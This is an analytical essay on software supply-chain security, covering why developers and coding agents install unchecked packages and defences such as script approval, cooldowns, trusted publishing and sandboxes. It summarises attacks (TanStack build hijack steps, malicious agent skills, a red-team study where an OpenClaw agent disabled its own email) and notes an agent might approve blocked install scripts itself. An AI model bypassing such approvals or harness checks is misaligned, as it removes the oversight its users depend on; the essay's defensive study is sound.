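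Nobody has measured the true share. The closest figures in the cases so far are for agents' skills. One analysis confirmed about 1 in 640 as malicious, which is near the private threshold, but it counted published skills, and people mostly install popular ones. Reviewing every skill would easily have been worthwhile during OpenClaw's first weeks, when about 17% of the skills analysed carried malicious code. It probably would not be worthwhile for someone installing a well-known tool in an ordinary year.

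The threshold also depends on the reviewer's skill. For someone who catches only one bad script in ten, reviewing is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 120 scripts is bad. Reviewing the 79 packages that an average npm package relies on, at ten minutes each, would take about 13 hours, not counting updates.

Herley's argument therefore explains well why so few pip users audit packages, but it explains the habituation experiments less well. The students who installed apps for three weeks faced the same risk on the last day as on the first, and refusing an app took no more effort. Yet they refused fewer dangerous apps as time went on, and changing the look of the notices prevented much of the decline. Neither result would be expected if the students were weighing effort against risk.

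Herley notes that his paper should not encourage anyone to ignore the advice, and he does not call the advice bad. He wants experts to measure actual harm, drop outdated advice and account for the time that following advice takes.

### Costs that fall on others

The two thresholds differ because the person who installs the software bears only part of the loss. Herley found a similar split in online banking. US banks absorbed almost all fraud losses, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days of discovering it.

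Developers have no such guarantee, but their mistakes often harm other people. Twilio lost some email addresses because its systems ran Codecov's altered script, and the owners of those addresses had no say in that. Dominic Tarr no longer used event-stream when he handed it over, so he had little to gain from investigating the new maintainer. Copay's users were at risk, and they had probably never heard of either man.

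If this explanation is right, employers should want stricter rules than their developers do. This happened with coding agents in June 2026, when GitHub gave companies a way to forbid the settings that let agents run everything without approval. But a stolen SSH key or an emptied bitcoin wallet hurts the developer too, and developers who have both on their machines still install packages without reading them. The neglect is worse because others bear some of the harm, but that doesn't fully explain it.

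### Reputation as a substitute for inspection

*curl … Trust as a privilege?*, a post on an open-source forum, complains that Docker, nvm and Homebrew can tell people to pipe a script into a shell, while people distrust smaller projects that give the same command, even when their scripts are safer. It also criticises people who consider a script safe because it is on GitHub, where anyone can publish one.

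Sandstorm's experience supports the complaint. People rejected it over the same kind of command that most Rust users were running that year, although Sandstorm, unlike Rust, explained how to verify its installer.

Relying on reputation makes some sense, because a well-known publisher has more to lose by cheating and a popular package has more users who might notice a problem. The infected keyv drew a public warning within an hour, whereas a bad release of an obscure package might go unnoticed for months. But an attacker who steals a publisher's account can exploit the publisher's reputation, as happened with keyv and LiteLLM. The criminals who copied Paperclip and Claude Code's installation page needed only a close resemblance to the originals.

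Votes can also mislead developers. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) cites an analysis of cryptographic code on Stack Overflow. The analysis found that insecure posts tended to have more views and higher scores, and often came from users with high standing on the site.

### Copying from examples

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested whether the source of an example affects the security of developers' code by giving Android developers common security problems to solve. Those who used Stack Overflow wrote code that worked but was less secure. According to the University of Maryland, where some of the researchers worked, the Stack Overflow users did worse on the security tasks than developers who used Android's official documentation.

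Fischer and colleagues studied the web search that precedes that step. They asked 192 developers to search Google for help with encryption and collected about 3,800 results. There was at least a 22.8% chance that one of the top three results led to insecure code.

The researchers then built a search engine that moved secure examples up the list and insecure ones down. In a second experiment, 218 developers solved three programming tasks with either this engine or the original. Nobody told them about security or asked them to do anything differently. The more they used the modified engine, the more secure and functional their solutions were. This effect did not appear with the original.

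These experiments concern encryption code, and the participants were the few who answered a mass email and finished the tasks. Install commands are probably even easier to copy, because they are one line long and usually need no changes. The official examples for Android encryption were the safer ones, but the usual advice to trust official documentation does not help with install commands. Developers find the piped installer in the official instructions for Rust, Claude Code and Codex.

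### What social proof can and cannot spread

People also copy each other's security behaviour. *Increasing security sensitivity with social proof* reports an experiment that showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about optional security features. Seven of the announcements mentioned other people's use of the features. The most effective simply gave the number of the viewer's friends who used them, and led 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement that didn't mention other users. This is a relative increase, and exploring a feature is easier than using it every day.

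In *Social Cybersecurity*, Das concludes from the experiment that social influence helps security features that are visible to other people, include them, and let users look after one another, but often works against features that lack these qualities. One reason, according to Das's *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security*, is that people may associate extra precautions with "shady geeks" they don't want to resemble.

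Colleagues can see that a developer used a package, and the registry counts the download, but almost nobody can see whether the developer read the code first. Social proof therefore encourages developers to install popular packages but not to check them. The critics' tone may not have helped either, since Peter W's sarcasm and Benson's capital letters were memorable but gave newcomers little reason to want to join the careful minority. No experiment has tested social proof on install habits, so its role here is inferred from findings on Facebook.

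### How far defaults go

Defaults account for some of the clearest changes in these habits. The caret became common after npm began writing it automatically. Few Firefox extension developers adopted Mozilla's voluntary toolkit, but Mozilla made its replacement mandatory.

But people do change some defaults. Most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its approval prompts or told it not to ask again about a shell command. Many npm projects also lack the lockfile that npm now creates automatically, though some of these projects may be older than the feature.

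Unlike the prompts, which interrupted people many times a day, the caret never interrupted anyone. Apparently, a default that saves effort can last for years without anyone agreeing with it, but users turn off one that demands effort once they find the setting. This explanation is close to Herley's, and the two work better together. People skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, and the default determines what happens when they do.

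### Was accepting the risk reasonable?

Running a piped installer without reading it was often reasonable for an individual developer. From 2000 until the Codecov attack, critics of these installers could point to few victims. Reading every script would have taken many hours, and the obvious alternative, a package from a Linux distribution, often ran its own scripts as root.

Hindsight also makes it easy to judge people unfairly. Vaughan's main point about Challenger is that the danger looked obvious only afterwards. npm's 2016 defence of install hooks was reasoned, but the same excuse is weaker there because Saccone had described in advance how a worm would spread.

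The argument is weakest for publishers and registries, because they had easier options than reading code. Putting a script inside a function takes a few minutes and protects every user from running a half-finished download. Few npm packages have install hooks, so asking users for permission before running them would have caused limited disruption, though npm was right that package authors needed time to adapt. A company makes such a change once, and the effort is spread over millions of installations. If a check takes a developer ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the risk at which it becomes worthwhile falls from 1 in 600 to 1 in 36,000, even counting only the developer's own time.

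### Rehberger's argument about AI companies

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe although it is neither, especially when an attacker can plant instructions in what the model reads. They let this output trigger actions with real consequences, and because most of these actions go well, they become less careful or drop human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

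Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, endorsed the essay and connected it to an older worry of his. Prompt injection had not yet caused economic harm that made headlines, and he wondered whether anyone would care until it did.

Rehberger's description fits both the developers who bypassed approval prompts against Anthropic's advice and some decisions by vendors. Anthropic told the researchers who tricked Claude through the Hookify plugin that it was working as designed, which was much the same reply npm gave Saccone.

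It is harder to argue that trust in the new automated checks confuses luck with security, because Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own checks and published how often they failed.

Publishing tests is not enough, though, because NASA also tested and documented its seals. Vaughan's account highlights who can overrule a decision. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and authority, and could not run independent tests that might have challenged its engineers. The outside firms that tested Claude Code's auto mode were not fully independent of Anthropic either, so users rely largely on Anthropic's own account of a risk it has decided to take.

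Willison's question implies that companies will act only after a public disaster. Luu similarly argues that the older companies Google and Microsoft became good at security after embarrassing failures, not because of a convincing essay. Codecov likewise replaced its script after the breach, and GitHub announced its security plan for npm after Shai-Hulud.

The prediction has been less accurate in two respects. Agent vendors introduced automated checks without waiting for a disaster, mainly because users were tired of prompts. A disaster also does not always end a habit. Five years after the Codecov attack, Anthropic was recommending a piped installer as the main way to get Claude Code.

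### Pressure to produce more

Vaughan's culture of production has a close parallel in companies that tell programmers to produce more with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set such a target in June 2025, asking each engineer to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

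The company approached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and total volume more than tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
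| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many as before without comment.

The order seems to have mattered less than the tools. Output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, not counting the increase that the researchers attribute to developers starting to use AI. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments, once the researchers allowed for author, month and size. Reviewers apparently ran out of time while they were still suspicious of AI's work, which fits Herley's view of attention as a limited resource better than Rehberger's picture of people becoming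 less cautious.

It is not clear that anything went wrong as a result. The merge rate and the share of changes that developers later reversed both stayed flat. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that these measures miss security incidents and gradual decline. An unnoticed malicious dependency would not show up in either measure. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so other firms may have seen smaller changes.

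Stable numbers also make skipping human review feel safe. If a third of pull requests go without human review and nothing visibly changes, managers have little reason to restore it, whether the code is sound or the damage has not appeared yet.

### Which of these forces act on agents?

Copying and defaults directly affect agents. Models repeat package versions that were popular in their training data, and they follow a project's README much as a hurried developer would. When a tool supplies the newest version by default, they mostly use that version instead.

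Boredom does not seem to affect AI agents. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, while the automated check did not get worse. A model also cannot become complacent the way NASA's engineers did, because its weights stay the same from one session to the next. If agents grow more careless over the years, the cause will be their training or the choices of the people who configure them.

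The burdens Herley described still matter, but they fall on the people using agents. Anthropic chose a check that catches fewer dangerous actions because a stricter one would have interrupted users too often. Harm to others matters too, since a vendor gains customers by making its agent more convenient and loses little when a customer installs malware.

Agents differ most from people in how they respond to instructions. The developer in pip's survey who admitted to never auditing packages knew what to do but lacked the time or will. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not been asked to look for flawed versions, but it spotted them reliably once Bagmar and Saraf told it to check. Nothing suggests that the model's habit depends on what it expects others to do, so calling it a norm in Bicchieri's sense would be misleading. The norm is held by the people who think it unnecessary to ask for the check.

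### How agents' habits can change

A few companies set the defaults for most coding agents. Hundreds of projects adopted piped installers separately, so no single decision could have reversed that habit. Anthropic, by contrast, changed who approves most Claude Code commands in one release. The difference is partly one of degree, because npm had the same kind of control over the default caret in version ranges and chose not to use it.

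Vendors can also measure how developers use their agents. Anthropic can count how many sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, whereas nobody knows how many people ran Helix Code's command. Vendors should therefore be able to notice a bad habit early, but outsiders know only what the vendors publish.

Companies can retrain a model in a way that nobody can retrain a profession, but they do not always get the result they want, or perhaps do not try. In Churilov's test, the best model of 2026 invented package names about as often as the best model of 2024.

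Habits around agents also form much faster. Fifteen years passed between Helix Code's command and Rust's. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how OpenClaw spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, even though the assistant acts without being asked and is most useful with access to its user's whole digital life. By late January, criminals were filling its registry with malicious skills. At that speed, users adopt a practice before researchers can study it, though vendors can also correct a mistake within months.

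Whether experience reveals a rare risk depends on the number of installs. Suppose 1 install in 60,000 is bad. A developer who installs ten things a week would expect to meet a bad one about every 115 years, and could reasonably conclude from a career of doing this that the habit is safe. If one company's agents make a million installs a day with the same habit, they will meet about 17 bad ones daily. The company could see this pattern even though no single user would.

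## Ways to change the defaults

Few developers have followed the advice to check every package, which takes effort at every installation. Other measures take effort only once, such as deciding which install scripts may run. A few require no effort from individual developers because a registry, a vendor or a sponsor has already done the work. The web switched to encrypted connections largely in this way.

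### How the web switched to HTTPS

In 2015 a website owner who wanted HTTPS usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit whose early sponsors included Mozilla, Cisco and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, began issuing free certificates to the public that December. Its system let a server prove it controlled a domain, fetch the certificate and renew it automatically.

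Browser makers then began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages. Chrome had shown an alarming warning for a faulty certificate but none for a page with no encryption. In January 2017 it started marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

When Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate in February 2020, it reported that HTTPS had grown from 58% of page loads worldwide in June 2017 to 81%, and from 64% to 91% in the United States. Google's figures for Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Neither set of figures separates the effect of free certificates from the effect of the labels. More than half of page loads already used HTTPS a year before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page, and Google had been ranking encrypted sites slightly higher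 in its search results since 2014.

Visitors had to do nothing. Sponsors and donors funded Let's Encrypt, which served about 192 million websites in 2020 on a budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. Hosting companies did much of the remaining work by switching their customers' sites to HTTPS. Sites that nobody maintained any longer lost out, and the programmer Dave Winer objected that Google was making harmless old pages look dangerous.

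Package managers can follow the same order as the web's move to encryption by making the safe choice easy before they make the unsafe one inconvenient. Their task is harder in one respect, because a package may not work if its install hook is blocked, whereas encrypting a page doesn't change how it looks to the reader.

### Install hooks that need permission

pnpm, a rival to npm that uses the same registry, stopped running dependencies' install hooks in January 2025. Its developers summed up the change in pnpm (2025) as an end to trusting installed packages implicitly. Users now list the packages whose scripts may run. Gooding's *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* (2025) reported that the change led to a debate about compatibility and disrupted workflows.

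npm 12 made the same change 18 months later. A developer can list the dependencies that have install scripts, approve the ones they trust and block the rest. npm records the decisions in `package.json`, so one person's review can serve everyone who works on the project. The project's own scripts still run as before.

npm 12 also blocks two less obvious ways for packages to run code. If a package contained a file named `binding.gyp`, which holds instructions for compiling code, npm used to start a build even if the package listed no hook. The security company Socket tracked several waves of attacks that used this to get past scanners. npm 12 blocks these automatic builds. Before the release, GitHub explained that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could also replace the Git program with one of its own, which ran code even for users who had turned hooks off. npm 12 no longer fetches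 dependencies from Git or other web addresses without permission.

By default, npm 12 skips unapproved scripts, prints a warning and completes the installation. A separate setting turns the warning into an error. pnpm 11 treats unapproved scripts as an error by default. Skipping them with a warning suits most projects, since few packages have hooks, but a package that needed its script may fail later in a way that is harder to trace.

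Approval can also become a formality. The command `npm approve-scripts --all` approves every pending script at once. pnpm 11 accepts approvals as a command, with no menu, so a coding agent can give them as easily as a person can. An agent trying to repair a failed build might approve the scripts itself, unless its harness stops it. None of the experiments on agents' installations covers this. A broad approval can outlast the reason for it. pnpm lets users approve one exact version of a package, but someone who approves all versions of esbuild has also approved whatever an attacker might publish under that name.

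No figures show how many developers have moved to npm 12. Attackers can also do without hooks, as the worm of September 2026 did.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A cooldown is a rule that blocks the installation of a new release until it is some days old. It works because people usually find malicious releases quickly. William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in November 2025, found that attackers had less than a week to infect anyone in eight of the ten attacks he examined (cited in Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*).

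Many attacks end much sooner. In September 2025 an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed them after roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Malicious versions of Axios, another popular package, lasted about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*.

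GitHub also reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived releases. Both reviews probably overstate how well cooldowns work, because neither can include attacks that nobody has noticed. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against code that stays dormant. The malicious code behind the event-stream attack went unnoticed for more than seven weeks.

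Several tools added the option between September 2025 and February 2026, but only some made it the default. Dependabot, in the table below, is GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's dependencies:

| Tool | Default wait | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days, except for security updates | July 2026 |
| pnpm | One day | April 2026 |
| npm | None, though users can set one | February 2026 (optional setting) |

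These defaults still let some very new releases through. Dependabot's default applies only to the updates it proposes, so a developer or agent who runs `npm install` directly can still get a release that is minutes old. pnpm's default covers direct installs, but according to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if pnpm selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exemptions and continues the installation. A stricter setting is available.

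Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects on moral grounds that people who wait are safe only because others install the release first and get hacked. Paterson also points out that a cooldown is easy to bypass by accident. A developer who had set one for a project but ran `pip install litellm` outside that project could still have installed the malicious LiteLLM.

The objection is strongest for attacks discovered through their victims. Automated scanners can inspect a release as soon as it appears without running it on anyone's working machine, and Paterson agrees that they are getting good. When scanners find the attacks, people who wait aren't exploiting anybody. But scanners need time, and developers without a cooldown are exposed in the meantime.

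Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would hold each release for a few days before making it public. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would find out about any release they had not made. Debian similarly makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing distribution. A queue would protect everyone, including people who have never heard of cooldowns, and package managers would not each have to build their own cooldowns.

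It would also delay every ordinary bug fix, and somebody would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the delay. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review. Microsoft, which owns npm through GitHub, could presumably afford the staff, but Python's registry belongs to a nonprofit foundation.

### Publishing tied to a verified build

Worms spread through npm by stealing the tokens that maintainers use to publish. Maintainers don't need to store such a token if they use trusted publishing, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced in July. The maintainer specifies on npm which repository and which workflow (a file of automated build steps) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying it, and npm exchanges this for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a provenance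 record automatically.

Maintainers have to set up trusted publishing once for each package, and users don't need to do anything. In May 2026, only some important packages had adopted it. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* looked at 27 of the most downloaded packages, which is too few to draw strong conclusions about the rest of the registry.

Attackers responded by taking over the build instead of stealing the token. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for provenance, describes how this happened to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, in May 2026:

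1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated workflow ran the attacker's code with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. That code planted files in a cache that the real release workflow later loaded.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code took the identity token from memory and published to npm directly.

On 1 June, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a worm called Miasma. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches. The packages had valid provenance, and every check in the path passed. Later that month, GitHub changed defaults that had made the TanStack attack possible. Its standard step for fetching code now refuses strangers' proposed changes in the riskiest situations, and less trusted workflows can no longer change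 the shared cache.

Another flaw became public in October. npm had recorded the approved repository by its name, such as `owner/project`, rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages and carried out the attack on one of its own. GitHub permanently retires the names of some busy repositories, and Bloom's count excludes those.

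The flaw affected only packages that nobody had yet published from the approved repository, because npm checked the permanent number only after the first release (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). Together, these packages had about a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

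GitHub's fix cancels any new arrangement that has not led to a successful release within 48 hours. Maintainers who publish promptly do not have to do anything extra. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but did not release the fix until 2 October. In April, GitHub (2026) had already described the same danger for workflows that log in to cloud services, and had added permanent numbers to those logins. The statements npm received also contained these numbers, so npm only had to check them.

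Bloom, a company that sells protection, argues that coding agents make such flaws more dangerous. Using data from a few dozen organisations, it estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. An exposed package is not necessarily malicious, so the incident shows that agents encounter such packages but not that anyone had hijacked one.

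Since May 2026, maintainers have also been able to let an automated build submit a package, then approve it with two-factor login before it is published. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can submit packages but not publish them. npm plans to block older tokens that bypass two-factor login from publishing directly, starting in January 2027.

This brings back an approval prompt, but the people who see it are in a better position to judge it than the users of a coding agent, because they get only one request per release and a request for a release they did not start is suspicious. A thief with one of the new tokens could still change the labels that determine which existing version npm installs by default, and so steer users to an old release with known flaws.

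### Limiting what an agent's commands can reach

Hooks, cooldowns and verified publishing are meant to keep bad code off the machine. A sandbox limits what that code can do if it gets through. The developer doesn't have to do anything until an agent needs something outside those limits, so a sandbox can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This is evidence about convenience more than safety, but whether people leave a safeguard on depends largely on how convenient it is.

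A strict sandbox becomes annoying when an agent has to install packages. Codex's sandbox requires approval at that point, while Cursor's does not. But a list of permitted addresses like Cursor's is weaker protection than it seems against the worms of 2025 and 2026, which republished themselves through npm's registry and leaked stolen data through public GitHub repositories. A developer's sandbox may need to permit access to both npm and GitHub. Keeping publishing tokens and cloud keys out of the sandbox would help more, because a worm there could not read them. Build servers have the same problem. GitHub is testing a firewall for them, but so far it only records where their traffic goes.

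Isolation also does not protect what the owner deliberately hands over. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines and invited twenty researchers to try to misuse them for two weeks in February 2026. The agents could not reach the researchers' personal machines, but they had email accounts, chat access and broad control of their virtual machines. The participants found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, an agent disabled its email program to protect a secret that somebody other than its owner had told it.

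The experiment gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default and ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, so ordinary users should fare better. The experiment also had no comparison group without isolation, so it doesn't measure how much harm the virtual machines prevented.

### Should an agent take the newest release or wait?

YUL, a program by Sharma and colleagues, makes agents use the newest release of every dependency. A cooldown forbids this for the first few days after a release. Suppose the invented package `red` has been at version 1.4.2 for months, and version 1.4.3 appears at 09:00 on day 2. YUL would make agents use 1.4.3 right away, while a cooldown would keep them on 1.4.2 for a few more days.

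In one case, 1.4.3 repairs a security flaw in 1.4.2, and the maintainer announces the flaw at the same time. In the other, 1.4.2 is sound and 1.4.3 comes from an attacker. The registry removes it after three hours, as with Axios. An agent installing `red` afresh would get:

| Time of installation | Newest-release rule | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix: day 1 | 1.4.2, flaw not yet public | 1.4.2, flaw not yet public |
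| Security fix: day 2 to day 9, from 09:00 to 09:00 | 1.4.3, repaired | 1.4.2, flaw now public |
| Security fix: from 09:00 on day 9 to the end of day 10 | 1.4.3, repaired | 1.4.3, repaired |
| Malicious release: day 1 | 1.4.2, safe | 1.4.2, safe |
| Malicious release: day 2, 09:00 to 12:00 | 1.4.3, malicious | 1.4.2, safe |
| Malicious release: from 12:00 on day 2 to the end of day 10 | 1.4.2, safe | 1.4.2, safe |

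The cooldown leaves a known flaw in place for seven days, while the newest-release rule exposes the project to malware for three hours. Length alone is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker still has to find and exploit the flaw, whereas the malicious release acts at once. A machine infected during those three hours also stays infected after npm returns to 1.4.2, and the attacker still has any keys stolen from it.

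A rough calculation can show whether a project should wait before installing new releases. Let *F* be the number of urgent fixes the project's dependencies receive in a year, *d* the length of the cooldown in days, and *q* the daily chance that someone exploits an unpatched flaw. Let *M* be the expected number of malicious releases a year and *w* the chance that the project installs one before its removal. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting is better when *M* × *w* is greater than *F* × *d* × *q*.

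If *F* = 20, *d* = 7 and *q* = 0.0001, figures chosen only for illustration, the right side is 0.014. *M* is 0.05, from the earlier example of a project with about 500 dependencies. A project that makes one fresh installation a day, at a random time, has a one in eight chance of installing during a three-hour window, so the left side is about 0.006 and the newest-release rule is the better choice. A build server that installs every three hours is certain to install during the window, so the left side is 0.05 and waiting is better. Agents and automated builds that install more often than people do therefore have more to gain from a cooldown.

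Sharma and colleagues correctly object that cooldowns keep projects on old versions longer. But they also cite an industry report in which the median dependency in running services was 278 days behind its latest major version. An extra week matters little to a project that far behind, though it matters more to a team that updates promptly. It will matter more to everyone if attackers get faster at exploiting published flaws.

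Most of the conflict disappears if urgent fixes can skip the wait. A combined rule for choosing a version could work like this:

1. Discard every version with a known flaw.
2. Discard every version younger than the cooldown, unless a security advisory names that exact version as the fix.
3. Install the newest version that remains.
4. If none remains, stop and ask a person.

In the first case, this rule would reject 1.4.2 and accept 1.4.3 as soon as the advisory appeared on day 2. In the second, it would keep 1.4.2 throughout. Dependabot already exempts security updates from its waiting period. pnpm comes close, since its `audit --fix` command adds the fixed version named in each advisory to the list of exemptions (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*).

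The rule depends on accurate advisories. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can call a malicious release an urgent security fix, so somebody outside the project has to confirm the claim before the exemption applies. The exemption should also cover only one version. When pnpm introduced its cooldown, it gave an example that exempted every future release of webpack, a widely used build tool, which would also let in a malicious release.

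The checks also have to work together. In the malicious case, YUL as built would tell an agent to pin `red` at 1.4.3. Because no older version would fit that request, pnpm's default setting, as the release notes describe it, could exempt 1.4.3 from the cooldown and install it. Both tools would be working as their developers intended. The program that instructs the agent therefore needs to account for the cooldown and recommend the newest version that the package manager will accept. It also needs to identify itself, because DeepSeek's model sometimes treated YUL's corrections as an attack.

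### Guidance, standards and law

In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published instructions that developers can give to AI code assistants. One is to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues quote this instruction and call it weak because an agent might not obey it. The instruction also has the same drawback as the newest-release rule.

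Written guidance may still help agents more than it has helped people, because a harness can give it to them in every session, while a developer reads it once and forgets it. Bagmar and Saraf's tests suggest that the guidance should be a list of specific checks, and one should cover the age of a release.

NIST, the US standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorization and security. Authorization standards could specify, for example, how a harness records which person allowed an agent to publish a package. The initiative's priorities do not yet change what agents do, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

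The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, creates legal duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. The text sets two main dates. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting it. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027:

- Products must go on sale without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings.
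- Manufacturers must take due care when they include other people's components, including open-source ones.
- They must keep a list of at least the direct dependencies.
- They must provide security updates, which should install automatically by default where that is suitable.

Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act holds the company that sells the finished product responsible for what is in it, which moves some of the loss from customers back to the people who chose the dependencies. It does not regulate how developers install packages on their own machines, but it gives employers a reason to pay for checks that their developers would not think worth the time.

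The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code without commercial purpose, and according to its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. It therefore puts little direct pressure on the registries, which could change the most installations with the least effort. Companies that sell coding agents in the EU probably count as manufacturers and could have to defend their default settings.

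### Who can act and what evidence they have

The parties that could change these habits differ in what they ask of developers, and in whether anyone has measured the result:

| Who acts | Example | What it asks of each developer | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry or package manager | npm 12's block on hooks | Upgrading, then approving a few scripts | No figures yet on upgrades or approvals |
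| Update service | Dependabot's three-day wait | Nothing | Older evidence that update services speed up upgrades; none yet on the wait |
| Package maintainers | Trusted publishing | Nothing from users, one setup per package from maintainers | About half of 27 leading packages had adopted it |
| Harness maker | A check before each change or command | Nothing, unless the check blocks something | Strong results in small experiments |
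| Employer | Company-wide rules | Keeping to the rules | No figures yet |
| Law | Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing directly | Main duties not yet in force |

In an older study that Sharma and colleagues cite, projects with automatic update proposals upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without them. The update service may not account for the whole difference, because projects that use one may also have more careful owners. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines which popular projects adopt and abandon cooldowns, and leaves the effect of cooldowns on security to later research.

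Harness makers can draw on the best experimental results, which come from YUL and from Bagmar and Saraf's check. A vendor could test similar checks on millions of real sessions and publish the findings.

Employers can cover some cases that the others miss. A company can make all its machines download packages through an internal registry and apply a cooldown there, which would also cover a `pip install` run outside any project. Developers and agents would not have to configure anything. The company would pay to run the registry and for staff to approve exceptions when a team needs a release sooner.
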